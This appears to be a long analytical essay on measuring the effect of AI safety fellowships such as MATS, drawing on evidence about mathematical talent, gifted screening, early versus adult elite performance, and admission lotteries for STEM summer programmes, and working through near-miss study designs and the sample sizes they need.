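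Contestants from poorer countries were much less likely to become mathematicians than contestants from rich countries with the same score. The table shows the gaps in percentage points, with 95% margins of error calculated from the published standard errors. The last row covers medallists only.

| Outcome | High-income countries | Gap for upper-middle-income | Gap for lower-middle-income | Gap for low-income |
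|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics doctorate | 26.3% | −4.0 (± 3.3) | −10.1 (± 2.7) | −15.2 (± 3.3) |
| Doctorate from a top-ten university | 8.0% | −2.5 (± 2.0) | −2.2 (± 1.8) | −3.1 (± 2.4) |
| Academic job in mathematics | 26.1% | +0.2 (± 5.1) | −4.9 (± 4.5) | −11.1 (± 5.1) |

Agarwal and Gaule also report that contestants from low-income countries produced 34% fewer publications and received 56% fewer citations than equally talented people from high-income countries. Those percentages are too large because they come from differences of 0.337 and 0.560 in natural logarithms, which correspond to falls of 29% and 43%. As in the Chilean accelerator study, most people probably have a value of zero, so the estimates largely reflect how many published at all.

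A rough calculation suggests that most of the loss comes from people who never became mathematicians. For contestants from high-income countries, the average logarithm for publications was 0.531. If only the 26.3% with doctorates published, the average among them was about 2.0. A fall of 15.2 percentage points in the share with doctorates would then lower the overall average by 0.31, about nine-tenths of the gap.

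Explanations other than a lack of opportunity are possible. Students in poorer countries may enter the contest mainly to get into a good university and care less about mathematics. They may also train harder for it, so the same score would reflect less ability. However, Agarwal and Gaule point out that the training available is probably better in rich countries. Medallists from low-income countries were not clearly more likely to work in other academic subjects or in industry, but some may have had good jobs that an online search didn't find.

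Agarwal and Gaule estimate that contestants would have published 10% more papers and received 17% more citations if all of them had been as productive as those from high-income countries. Some of that gain would probably have displaced other people's output. Agarwal and Gaule cite Borjas and Doran, who found that Soviet mathematicians arriving in the United States after the Soviet Union collapsed displaced some American mathematicians.

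These results are good evidence of unused talent, but they don't show how much of it a particular programme could recover. Among contestants with similar scores, about 26 in 100 from high-income countries and 11 in 100 from low-income countries earn a mathematics doctorate. Suppose a foundation offers scholarships to 100 contestants from low-income countries. About 11 would have earned a doctorate anyway. Matching the high-income rate would take about 15 more. The scholarships might persuade most of those 15 to do a doctorate, but they might persuade none if the contestants had left mathematics to support their families or because they preferred other work. To find out, the foundation would have to offer scholarships to some contestants and not to others.

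### Finding talent at 13

The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth at Johns Hopkins University began looking for talented children in 1971. According to Lubinski, Webb and colleagues (2001), the organisers invited students, mostly in seventh and eighth grade, who had scored in the top few per cent on their schools' standardised tests. These students took tests such as the SAT years before most people do. A test meant for 17-year-olds can separate very able 13-year-olds who would all get nearly full marks on a test for their own age.

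*Life paths and accomplishments of mathematically precocious males and females* (Lubinski, Benbow and Kell, 2014) followed up 1,650 people who had been in the top 1% for mathematical reasoning at 13. About four decades later, 4.1% had tenure at a major research university and 2.3% were top executives at well-known companies. Together they had published 7,572 refereed articles, secured 681 patents and won $358 million in grants.

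*Intellectual Precocity* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2021) reports that even within the top 1%, people in the highest quarter were more likely to earn doctorates, patents and high incomes than people in the lowest quarter. Of 320 participants who had scored in the top 1 in 10,000 in mathematics or verbal reasoning, 44% earned a doctorate, compared with less than 2% of the general population, and 15% earned a patent, compared with about 1%.

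The test predicted success well, but that doesn't mean the talent search caused any of it. A child who can do college-level mathematics at 13 is likely to do well with or without a talent search, so the general population is a poor comparison group. A better one would be children with the same scores who were never contacted or offered anything, but the organisers only learned the scores of children who took part.

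Lubinski and Benbow make a causal claim about acceleration (letting children move through school material faster). In two 25-year studies, people who had been accelerated more went on to publish more than others of similar ability. But children who push to move ahead may also be more ambitious, and Lubinski and Benbow's own evidence shows that people of equal ability differ greatly in their interests and in how many hours they are willing to work.

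### Children whom nobody put forward

A talent search can find only the children it tests. *Who Becomes an Inventor in America?* (Alex Bell, Raj Chetty and colleagues, 2019) linked patents to tax records to study what happens to the others. As Agarwal and Gaule report, children from the richest 1% of families were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from families below the median income. Children with high mathematics scores in third grade (age eight or nine) were more likely to become inventors, but a large gap by family income remained among children with the same scores.

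Bell and colleagues argue that part of the reason is exposure to inventors. Children whose families moved to an inventive area when they were young were more likely to become inventors, and they tended to work on the same technologies as the inventors around them. Girls were more likely to invent in a field if they grew up near women who did, while the number of men made no such difference. Better schools, or unusual traits of the families who move to inventive areas, wouldn't easily explain such a specific pattern.

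Adults can also fail to notice talented children who are already in their schools. Florida requires an IQ of at least 130 for its gifted programmes, or 116 for children who are learning English or whose family income is low enough for free or cheaper school lunches. Card and Giuliano (2016), in *Universal screening increases the representation of low-income and minority students*, studied a large district that had relied on parents and teachers to refer children for IQ tests. An Institute of Education Sciences grant record, *gifted education program participation and program impacts*, identifies the district as Broward County. Black and Hispanic children made up 60% of its third-graders but only 28% of those with gifted status.

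In spring 2005 the district began giving every second-grader a short nonverbal test and referring those with high scores for a full IQ test. It did not change the IQ thresholds. The table compares the share of third-graders with gifted status in the two years before screening and the two years after. The last column gives the estimated effect in percentage points, adjusted for existing trends, with 95% margins of error calculated from the published standard errors.

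| Third-graders | Before | After | Effect of screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3.3% | 5.5% | +1.5 (± 0.6) |
| Eligible at IQ 116 | 1.4% | 4.3% | +2.5 (± 0.8) |
| Eligible at IQ 130 | 5.1% | 6.6% | +0.6 (± 1.0) |
| Hispanic | 2.1% | 5.7% | +2.7 (± 1.2) |
| Black | 1.1% | 2.7% | +0.9 (± 0.8) |
| White | 5.8% | 7.6% | +0.7 (± 1.4) |

The lower threshold existed before the screening began, but it did little for children whom nobody referred. Among the children eligible at 116, those found by screening had about the same average IQ as those the old system would have found, and a fifth of them scored 130 or more. Their school results were lower, which may be why teachers had overlooked them.

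The district cut its funding for IQ tests in 2007 and suspended the screening in 2010. By 2011 the share of children with gifted status had fallen back to where it started, so the earlier rise probably didn't come from parents and teachers getting better at spotting talent. The screening was also fairly cheap, since the district gave between three and four extra IQ tests for each extra child it identified. But the study covers a single district, and while it shows that screening found more children who met the standard, it doesn't show whether gifted classes helped them.

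### Better choices or a larger pool

A programme can try to pick better from the people who apply or try to reach good people who would not have applied, and the two can have quite different effects. In the earlier example, a fellowship has 100 places and 80 fellows end up in the field, but 60 would have got there anyway, so its effect is 20 people. The fellowship then starts using a test that predicts success better to choose from the same applicants. Now 90 fellows end up in the field, but 75 would have got there anyway, so the effect falls to 15.

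Suppose instead that the fellowship keeps its old selection method but gives ten of the places to equally able people who had never heard of the field. Seven of them enter it, and only one would have done so without the fellowship. The other 90 fellows contribute an effect of 18, as before, and the newcomers add six, for a total of 24. The placement rate falls slightly, from 80% to 79%, even though the fellowship does more good.

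Outreach won't always work this well. People who have never heard of a field may not like it, and finding them takes staff time. But a programme that judges itself by placement rates will tend to undervalue people who would not have entered the field on their own.

### Early stars and late developers

Early achievement may also poorly predict who will do the best work as an adult. *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance* (Güllich, Barth and colleagues, 2025) reviews 19 datasets covering 34,839 leading adult performers, including athletes, scientists, composers and chess players. It concludes that the best young performers and the best adults are nearly 90% different people.

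That figure is easy to misread. In the sports data, 82% of athletes who competed internationally as juniors did not do so as adults, and 72% of adult international athletes had not done so as juniors. Of 100 international juniors, 18 would therefore compete internationally as adults. Those 18 would make up 28% of the adult group, which would contain about 64 people. The two groups would then include 146 different people (100 + 64 − 18), of whom 18, or 12%, belong to both. Sport for Life's *90% of Elite Youth Performers Never Become Elite Adults* treats the share of people who are not in both groups as the failure rate, which is actually 82%.

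Early success can still be a very strong signal. Suppose the 100 juniors come from a population of 10,000 young athletes. Nearly one in five of the juniors reach international level as adults, compared with only 46 of the other 9,900, or about one in 215. Güllich and colleagues similarly report that the odds of adult success are 49 times as high for international juniors as for everyone else. Most adult stars come from the second group because it is so much larger.

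Güllich and colleagues nevertheless write that early top performance "is not a sensible selection criterion". With 100 places and no other information, a coach in this example would do far better to take the 100 juniors than 100 of the others. The advice makes sense only if the coach has another way to recognise the 46. Güllich and colleagues suggest looking for above-average early results and serious practice in more than one discipline, but they don't test how well a programme that selected this way would do.

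They also claim, more surprisingly, that the very best adults had performed worse when young than those just below them. World-class athletes had made slower early progress than national-class ones. Nobel laureates in physics and chemistry had less citation impact early in their careers than nominees who never won. Chess players ranked in the world's top three over a recent decade had averaged 62 rating points less at age 14 than those ranked fourth to tenth, but 48 points more at their peak.

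In an online discussion of the review, a commenter called arjie suggested this was Berkson's paradox, in which the way people enter a sample creates a misleading correlation. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 scientists become famous early. Ten of them win a Nobel Prize, and so do 45 of the other 900, so early fame doubles the chance of winning. But reputation also helps people get nominated, so another 40 of the early stars are nominated without winning, along with 45 of the others. Early stars then make up 18% of the winners (10 of 55) but 47% of the losing nominees (40 of 85), which makes early fame look like a disadvantage.

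Güllich and colleagues reject two other statistical explanations, a narrow range of ability and regression to the mean, because neither would produce a negative correlation. That argument doesn't rule out this explanation. Something similar could happen in sport if talent squads help early stars stay in the sport while late developers quit unless they are exceptional. It is less plausible for chess, where rankings depend on results, but the chess comparison covers only 24 players.

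It is also unclear how much of the evidence applies to research. In many sports, children who mature early have an advantage that disappears later, and too much training can injure them. The musical evidence is about experience during a career rather than childhood talent. It comes from 59 opera composers, whose operas did better if they had written more in other genres and less in the same genre. The scientific evidence starts in early adulthood. For instance, German Nobel laureates were less likely than winners of the country's top science award to have won a student scholarship, and they took longer to become professors.

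Studies that follow able teenagers into adulthood are more encouraging about early selection. Higher scores at 13 predicted more patents and doctorates, and higher IMO scores were associated with more Fields Medals. These findings don't directly contradict Güllich and colleagues, who mostly compare the very best adults with those just below them. But a programme choosing young applicants has to predict how they will do later, and early achievement helps with that.

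A record of medals or early publications is much less useful for deciding whom to reject than whom to accept. Contest problems have known solutions and a time limit, whereas a researcher may spend years on a question that turns out to have no answer. The mathematician Goro Shimura, quoted in *Great Mathematicians on Math Competitions and "Genius"*, thought that serious young mathematicians would "lose nothing by ignoring" the olympiad. Applicants may also lack medals or early publications because their school or country offered little chance to get them. A programme could judge applicants partly by what they did with the opportunities they had, and offer a short test at universities that rarely send it anyone.

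Safety fellowships that recruit olympiad medallists also have to consider what those people would do otherwise. According to *Where have the International Math Olympiad Gold Medallists Ended up*, OpenAI was among the top four employers of IMO gold medallists by 2025. For many medallists, a fellowship may therefore have more effect on what they work on in AI than on whether they enter the field.

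## Admission lotteries and near-miss studies for safety fellowships

Few selective programmes have admitted people by lottery. One exception is a set of free summer programmes for high-school students at a leading technical university in the north-eastern United States. In *Diversifying the STEM Pipeline*, Cohodes, Ho and Robles (2026) used a lottery among the applicants to measure how the programmes affected their college careers. They agreed not to name the university. The students were younger than safety fellows, but the university faced a similar problem because it had far more good applicants than places, and its staff did not want to turn away the best.

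### A lottery for summer places

Each year more than 2,000 students applied, and admissions staff narrowed the pool to between 600 and 750. Most of the remaining applicants were Black or Hispanic, and the group's mathematics scores were about two standard deviations above the national average. The university offered three programmes for the summer before the last year of school. In one, students lived on campus for six weeks and took a shortened version of the university's first-year courses. Another was a one-week engineering course on campus. The third ran online for six months, with about five days on campus. All three included advice on applying to college.

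The fullest account of the results is *STEM Summer Programs for Underrepresented Youth Increase STEM Degrees* (Cohodes, Ho and Robles, 2022), a working paper revised in 2024. Over the summers of 2014 to 2016, 231 students in the study received an offer for the six-week programme (87% took it up), 308 for the one-week programme (85%) and 472 for the online one (77%). The control group was the 1,073 students who received no offer. None of them got a place, though many found a different summer programme.

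The table gives the effects of an offer in percentage points, with 95% margins of error calculated from the published standard errors. The degree figures include only degrees finished within six years of leaving school.

| Outcome | Control group | Six weeks | One week | Online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Started at an elite college | 47.7% | +16.6 (± 12.7) | +13.4 (± 11.6) | +9.2 (± 6.9) |
| Started at the host university | 5.7% | +16.7 (± 8.0) | +5.9 (± 7.4) | +3.8 (± 3.9) |
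| Any bachelor's degree | 77.4% | +2.5 (± 7.1) | +8.8 (± 7.4) | +4.0 (± 3.7) |
| Degree from an elite college | 43.0% | +11.5 (± 12.0) | +14.8 (± 10.6) | +9.4 (± 7.3) |
| STEM degree | 52.0% | +11.5 (± 12.3) | +11.5 (± 10.8) | +2.8 (± 4.3) |

These are large effects for a single summer, but the margins of error are wide. The six-week programme's gain in STEM degrees is significant only at the 10% level.

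The lottery also had no control group for the strongest applicants, because staff wanted all of them to get something. The university drew lots among the three programmes for the higher-ranked group, and between the online programme and nothing for the next group. Staff also kept a few places out of the lottery, including 19 in 2014. The researchers therefore had to estimate the effect of a residential programme in two steps. Cohodes, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Residential versus Online?*, found that higher-ranked students offered a residential place were 9 points more likely to earn a STEM degree than those offered the online programme. In the next group, the online programme added 3 points compared with no offer. The two add up to 12 points, but this is the effect of a residential offer only if the online programme would have helped the higher-ranked students as much as it helped the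 next group.

### One week or six

The one-week programme did about as well as the six-week one and cost about $2,000 per student instead of $15,000. If those costs apply to students who attended, the six-week programme spent about $113,000 per additional STEM degree and the one-week programme about $15,000. The true difference is probably smaller, because the shorter programme relied on facilities and staff that the longer one paid for. The university has since stopped running the one-week programme.

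Among the higher-ranked students, the six-week and one-week residential programmes each produced about 9 more STEM degrees per 100 students than the online programme, but the margins of error were 13 points for six weeks and 10 for one. Either could be considerably better than the other, so the similar estimates don't prove that the extra five weeks were wasted. The six-week programme also had a much bigger effect on enrolment at the host university, which may have been what the university wanted most.

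A safety fellowship could test its own length in this way without rejecting anyone it would otherwise admit. For example, it could randomly assign admitted fellows to six or twelve weeks and see whether the longer version leads more of them to work in the field. This might show whether a programme could take twice as many people for the same money, though it would not measure the value of a fellowship compared with none.

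### What the summer changed

The programmes mainly changed which colleges students went to. They didn't make students more interested in science. About 93% of both the treatment and control groups planned to major in a STEM subject when surveyed after the summer.

To see how much the change of college mattered, Cohodes and colleagues looked up the usual graduation rate at each student's first college. For the online programme, the change of college implied a gain of 4.2 percentage points in graduation, and the actual gain was 4.0. For the one-week programme, the implied gain was 5 or 6 points and the actual gain was about 9. For the six-week programme, the actual gain was only about half the implied one. A similar calculation for STEM degrees suggests that the change of college could explain about 7 of the 11 points gained from the six-week programme and 2 of the 3 from the online programme,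 but only 1 of the 10 from the one-week programme.

So the college attended probably explains much of the effect, but the share is uncertain and seems to differ between programmes. The calculation also assumes that a college's graduation rate reflects how much it helps a new student graduate, but elite colleges have high rates partly because they admit people who are likely to graduate anywhere.

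Students went to different colleges partly because they applied to different ones. In the control group, about 32% applied to the host university and 19% of those got in, so about 6% of the whole group received an offer. The online programme raised the share applying to about 67%. If 19% of applicants had still got in, the extra applications alone would have raised the share admitted from 6% to 13%, which is 7 of the 9 percentage points by which it rose.

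The six-week programme raised applications further, to about 78%, but at the old success rate the extra applications would explain only 9 of the 21 percentage points by which admissions rose. The rest must have come from a higher success rate. Participants may have written better applications or learned more, or the university may have trusted students it had already selected and taught. Cohodes and colleagues think that changes in where students applied matter most overall, but accept that certification may have played some part at the host university. If an organisation runs a fellowship and later hires its own fellows, it would be similarly hard to tell whether they had improved or the organisation already trusted them.

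The University of Michigan's *From STEM to earn* (2026) reports a gain of 3% to 15% in predicted earnings. The study didn't measure earnings directly, so the researchers calculated them from what earlier students with the same college and subject went on to earn. The lottery also doesn't show how many other applicants lost a place at the host university as a result.

### A study from records that already exist

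No safety fellowship seems to have published a lottery of this kind. The 2026 audit of 17 fellowships proposes an easier study, which would use the application scores that programmes already store to compare the people they admitted with those they narrowly rejected. The main outcome would be whether someone was working full-time on AI safety 18 months after the admission decision, and the second would be whether they had published. An evaluator could check both using LinkedIn and conference proceedings, without surveying anyone.

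The summer programmes show why it is better not to depend on a survey. The following autumn, between 85% and 90% of the students offered a place answered the researchers' questions, but only 65% of the control group did. The researchers avoided this problem in their main results by using national enrolment records, which covered almost everyone.

LinkedIn is less complete than those records, and the gaps may be larger for near misses than for fellows. Suppose 60% of both groups work in the field, but the evaluator can find 95% of fellows and only 80% of near misses. If the evaluator counts everyone missing as having left the field, the measured shares are 57% and 48%, and the fellowship appears to have an effect of 9 percentage points when it had none. The evaluator should report how many people in each group could not be found, and show how the result changes under different assumptions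 about them.

The evaluator should also define "working on AI safety" before anyone looks at the outcomes, and decide whether it includes building more capable models at an AI company, part-time contract work, or another fellowship. A different person, who doesn't know which applicants were admitted, should then classify the jobs. The fellowship usually appears on the same profile as the job, so somebody would have to remove it before the classifier sees the profile.

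A programme that ran the analysis privately could publish the result only if it was good. In the discussion of the audit, one commenter raised this worry, and another suggested publishing the definitions and analysis plan in advance. That would help, particularly if an outside evaluator received the data before anyone knew the result.

Applicants also gave their information for a different purpose. The audit suggests asking past applicants for consent or, failing that, documenting a legitimate interest in using their data (a legal basis in European privacy law), and replacing names with codes. Future application forms could include a consent checkbox. Near misses who have left the field may be less likely to reply to a request for consent, which would bring back the problem with surveys.

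At least one programme has responded to the audit. ML4Good, which runs short AI safety courses, later published its impact assessment and said it would try to follow up rejected applicants from its next cohort.

### Finding the cutoff at MATS

MATS has the most applicants and the most detailed records, but its selection process only partly suits the proposed study. Mentors or groups of mentors mostly reviewed their own applicants until summer 2026, when MATS first gave applicants a central score. Older cohorts therefore have no comparable score, and the 18-month outcomes of the summer 2026 applicants will not be known until about the end of 2027.

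The score created one clear cutoff, since only the top 600 or so applicants could go on to apply to particular mentors. But a regression discontinuity at that cutoff would be almost useless, because mentors ranked hardly any of the lowest-scoring finalists. An applicant just above the cutoff was therefore barely more likely to get a place than one just below it.

There is no second cutoff further up. MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* reports that, when a finalist for empirical research whom a mentor ranked is compared with one whom no mentor ranked, the ranked finalist has the higher score 68% of the time, against 50% by chance. The score is therefore related to mentors' choices but does not determine them.

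A better comparison would use the mentors' rankings. In summer 2026 MATS made about 120 offers and put about 63 more people on a waiting list. An evaluator could compare the waitlisted applicants with the lowest-ranked fellows accepted by the same mentors. Waitlisted applicants who later received a place should still be counted as waitlisted, because counting them as fellows would move the applicants who were keenest or easiest to reach into the fellows' group. The comparison still assumes that mentors' reasons for ranking one person above another made little difference to how those people did later.

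Some evidence supports that assumption, since MATS could explain at most about a third of the variation in mentors' later ratings using information from applications. But mentors also use interviews and work tests, so their final choices could be better than applications alone would allow. The ratings are also rough, because mentors rate fellows on four qualities but a single overall impression accounts for 60% to 70% of the variation.

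Yale EA found that its application scores did not predict how fellows did. However, in two rounds it interviewed 37 and 40 people for about 15 places, so the fellows it could study had probably scored much alike. A senior researcher cited in the audit looked back at 60 junior AI safety researchers and found that the two who did best had first seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average". These cases make it plausible that the last person admitted and the first one rejected are similar, but a study using an admission lottery would not need to assume this.

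### How many people a study needs

A study has to be large enough to distinguish a real effect from luck. Researchers usually aim for 80% power, meaning that if the effect is real, four studies in five would find a statistically significant result at the 5% level. If *p*₁ is the share of losers who work in the field and *p*₂ the share of winners, the number of people needed in each group is roughly:

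*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

For a rise from 50% to 65%, this formula gives 7.85 × (0.25 + 0.2275) ÷ 0.0225, or 167. A slightly more exact formula, which the table uses, gives 170. The table shows the smallest gain a lottery could reliably detect if half of the losers enter the field anyway.

| People in each group | Smallest detectable gain (percentage points) |
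|---|---|
| 15 | 44 |
| 30 | 33 |
| 60 | 25 |
| 120 | 18 |
| 170 | 15 |
| 240 | 13 |
| 390 | 10 |

LASR Labs takes 12 to 16 people at a time, so a lottery for one cohort could detect only a very large effect. MATS could detect a gain of 18 points if it filled all 120 places in one round by lottery from 240 acceptable finalists. If it filled only half the places that way, it would need three rounds to reach 180 people in each group and detect a gain of about 15 points.

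A regression discontinuity needs several times as many people as a lottery because it estimates outcomes at the edge of each group's scores. A fitted line is about as precise as a simple average in the middle of the scores, but it is less precise at the edge, where any error in the slope adds to the error in the estimate. If scores are evenly spread and the evaluator fits a separate straight line on each side, the variance at the edge is four times that of an average, so the study needs about 680 people on each side instead of 170. The 680 on the admitted side would be more than five MATS cohorts. The study would need even more people if the cutoff did not always decide who got in, as at Start-Up Chile.

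Lottery losers who join other programmes also increase the sample size needed. Suppose that any fellowship raises a person's chance of entering the field by 15 percentage points, that 90% of winners attend, and that 30% of losers find an equally good fellowship elsewhere. Winning the lottery then raises the share who attend a fellowship by only 60 points, and the gap in outcomes falls from 15 points to 9. Detecting that gap takes about 470 people in each group. An evaluator should record who attended another programme but keep those people in the comparison.

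Pooling programmes is the obvious way to get enough people. If five programmes each contributed 34 winners and 34 losers, together they could detect an average gain as small as 15 points, while each alone could detect only a gain of about 32 points or more. But the average wouldn't show which programmes worked. An average of 15 points could mean that all five had the same effect, or that one had a very large effect and the rest did little.

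The evaluator also has to compare winners with losers within each programme before averaging the results across programmes. Suppose one fellowship has 80 winners and 20 losers, and 80% of both groups enter the field. Another has 20 winners and 80 losers, and 40% of both groups do. Neither fellowship has any effect. But if we pool the two fellowships, 72 of the 100 winners enter the field, compared with 48 of the 100 losers, which gives a false effect of 24 percentage points.

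### Getting people there sooner

Ryan Kidd of MATS objects that this kind of study would measure the wrong thing. He says the programme's main aim is to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, even if some would have entered the field anyway. He adds that fellows who could have gone straight into a good safety job would have done so, since MATS pays less and has less prestige.

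That last point shows that most fellows probably had no better offer at the time, but it doesn't show how long they would have waited for one, and a claim about speed depends on that. The audit's author replies that timing is easier to study than whether people enter the field at all, because public profiles usually show the date of a first job.

Suppose that 80 of 100 lottery winners and 80 of 100 losers eventually find a safety job. The winners start an average of 9 months after the admission decision and the losers an average of 15. After three years, the same share of each group is in the field, so a study that measured only that share would find no effect. But the winners have worked 2,160 months (80 × 27) and the losers 1,680 (80 × 21), so the fellowship has added 480 months, or 40 years, of work.

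Months worked in the field within a fixed period is a better measure than the average wait for a job. If a fellowship brings in people who would never have entered the field, and they take a long time to find work, the average wait gets longer even though nobody is worse off. Counting months worked, with zero for those who never start, avoids this problem. The count should start at the admission decision for both admitted and rejected applicants. It should exclude time on this or any other fellowship, because otherwise MATS fellows would appear to find work sooner just by attending MATS.

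A single check at 18 months could also overstate MATS's lasting effect, because it might find many more lottery winners than losers working in the field when most of the losers were about to catch up. Checking again after three years would show whether the difference lasted. If employers had a fixed number of jobs, though, even a real head start for one person could mean a longer wait for someone else.

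### Mentors and short timelines

Kidd's main objection to a lottery is that mentors choose the fellows. He says mentors are unpaid and the best ones want to work only with the best people, so MATS can't make them accept someone drawn at random. He also thinks good mentors are much scarcer than good fellows, which fits what *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports about senior researchers. If a programme lost its best mentors by running a lottery, the harm would outweigh the benefit of measuring its effect.

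But a lottery can be limited to candidates the mentor would accept. A mentor with two places could fill one as usual and name two candidates for the other, one of whom would be picked at random. The summer programmes protected some of their places in a similar way. Mentors with a clear favourite could opt out, though this would make the study smaller.

The loss from drawing lots would depend on how well mentors can tell close candidates apart. Suppose a programme fills 60 places by lottery from 120 candidates. The 60 its mentors would have chosen each have a 65% chance of doing well, and the other 60 each have a 60% chance. Fellows drawn at random would have an average chance of 62.5%, so the programme would lose 1.5 successful fellows on average. If the mentors are better judges than that, the loss is larger.

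Kidd also argues that there isn't time. He thinks AI will more likely than not match human abilities in all areas within a few years, so every cohort matters, and a fellowship's most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear. He doubts the findings would change much, since most alternatives to fellowships already have plenty of funding.

This is a fair argument against starting a lottery whose results would arrive in 2028 or later. It is a much weaker argument against a study of past applicants, which needs no change to any cohort and could start straight away with people who applied before mid-2025. The findings would help in choosing between fellowships and other kinds of work, and could also show whether MATS should add places, shorten the programme or put more effort into helping the people it now rejects.

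Kidd would welcome independent evaluation in principle and says that Coefficient Giving has done several detailed internal studies of MATS. He worries that an outsider without deep knowledge of AI safety would count jobs and papers that do little to reduce the risk. A comparison group doesn't solve this problem. An evaluator could ask experts to judge both groups' research without telling them who had been a fellow, but the near misses would have had less time and help to produce any.

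### The best few fellows

The lack of evidence on applicants far above a cutoff matters most if a few fellows produce most of a programme's results. Someone who has helped select ML4Good participants estimates that the best three in a group of 15 often achieve more than the other 12 combined. Those three are unlikely to have been borderline admissions, and no programme would willingly use a lottery to decide whether to admit its strongest applicants.

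The audit's author replies that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help, so the fellowship may make the most difference to borderline applicants. It may have the most effect on whether borderline applicants enter the field, but a small effect on an exceptional person can still be worth more than a large effect on a typical one. Suppose an exceptional researcher would produce 100 units of useful work without the fellowship, and the fellowship adds 5%, or 5 units. If a borderline fellow would produce 5 units in the field, and the fellowship raises their chance of entering it by 15 percentage points, it adds an expected 0.75 units.

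The evidence on who gains most is mixed. In the summer lottery, the six-week programme had similar effects on higher- and lower-rated students within each group. The higher-rated students gained more in some respects from the other two programmes; for instance, they were more likely to attend the host university after the one-week programme. These results don't support the idea that strong applicants have little to gain, but even the lower-rated students in the study had already beaten most applicants.

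A near-miss study is therefore more useful for deciding whether a fellowship should grow from 60 places to 70 than for deciding whether it should exist. To learn how a fellowship affects its strongest fellows, funders will have to rely on weaker evidence, such as what happened to strong applicants who declined an offer and detailed accounts of how particular organisations or research projects began.

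### Whether a draw is fair

Some commenters on the audit thought it would be harsh to reject an excellent applicant by lottery at an important point in their career. This would be a good objection if the programme could reliably tell who deserved the place. When it can't, a ranking also rejects people partly by luck, and they may believe they were worse. A programme that uses a lottery should say so before people apply and use it only to choose between candidates it can't confidently rank.

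One suggestion is to give applicants who lose the draw a certificate saying that they passed selection but missed out in the lottery. This would reduce the harm to them and might help employers. Because both groups could then show that they passed selection, the study would exclude most of the value of certification and measure mainly the effect of the training, mentoring and contacts. These cost the most to provide, so a funder might find that estimate more useful than the total effect.
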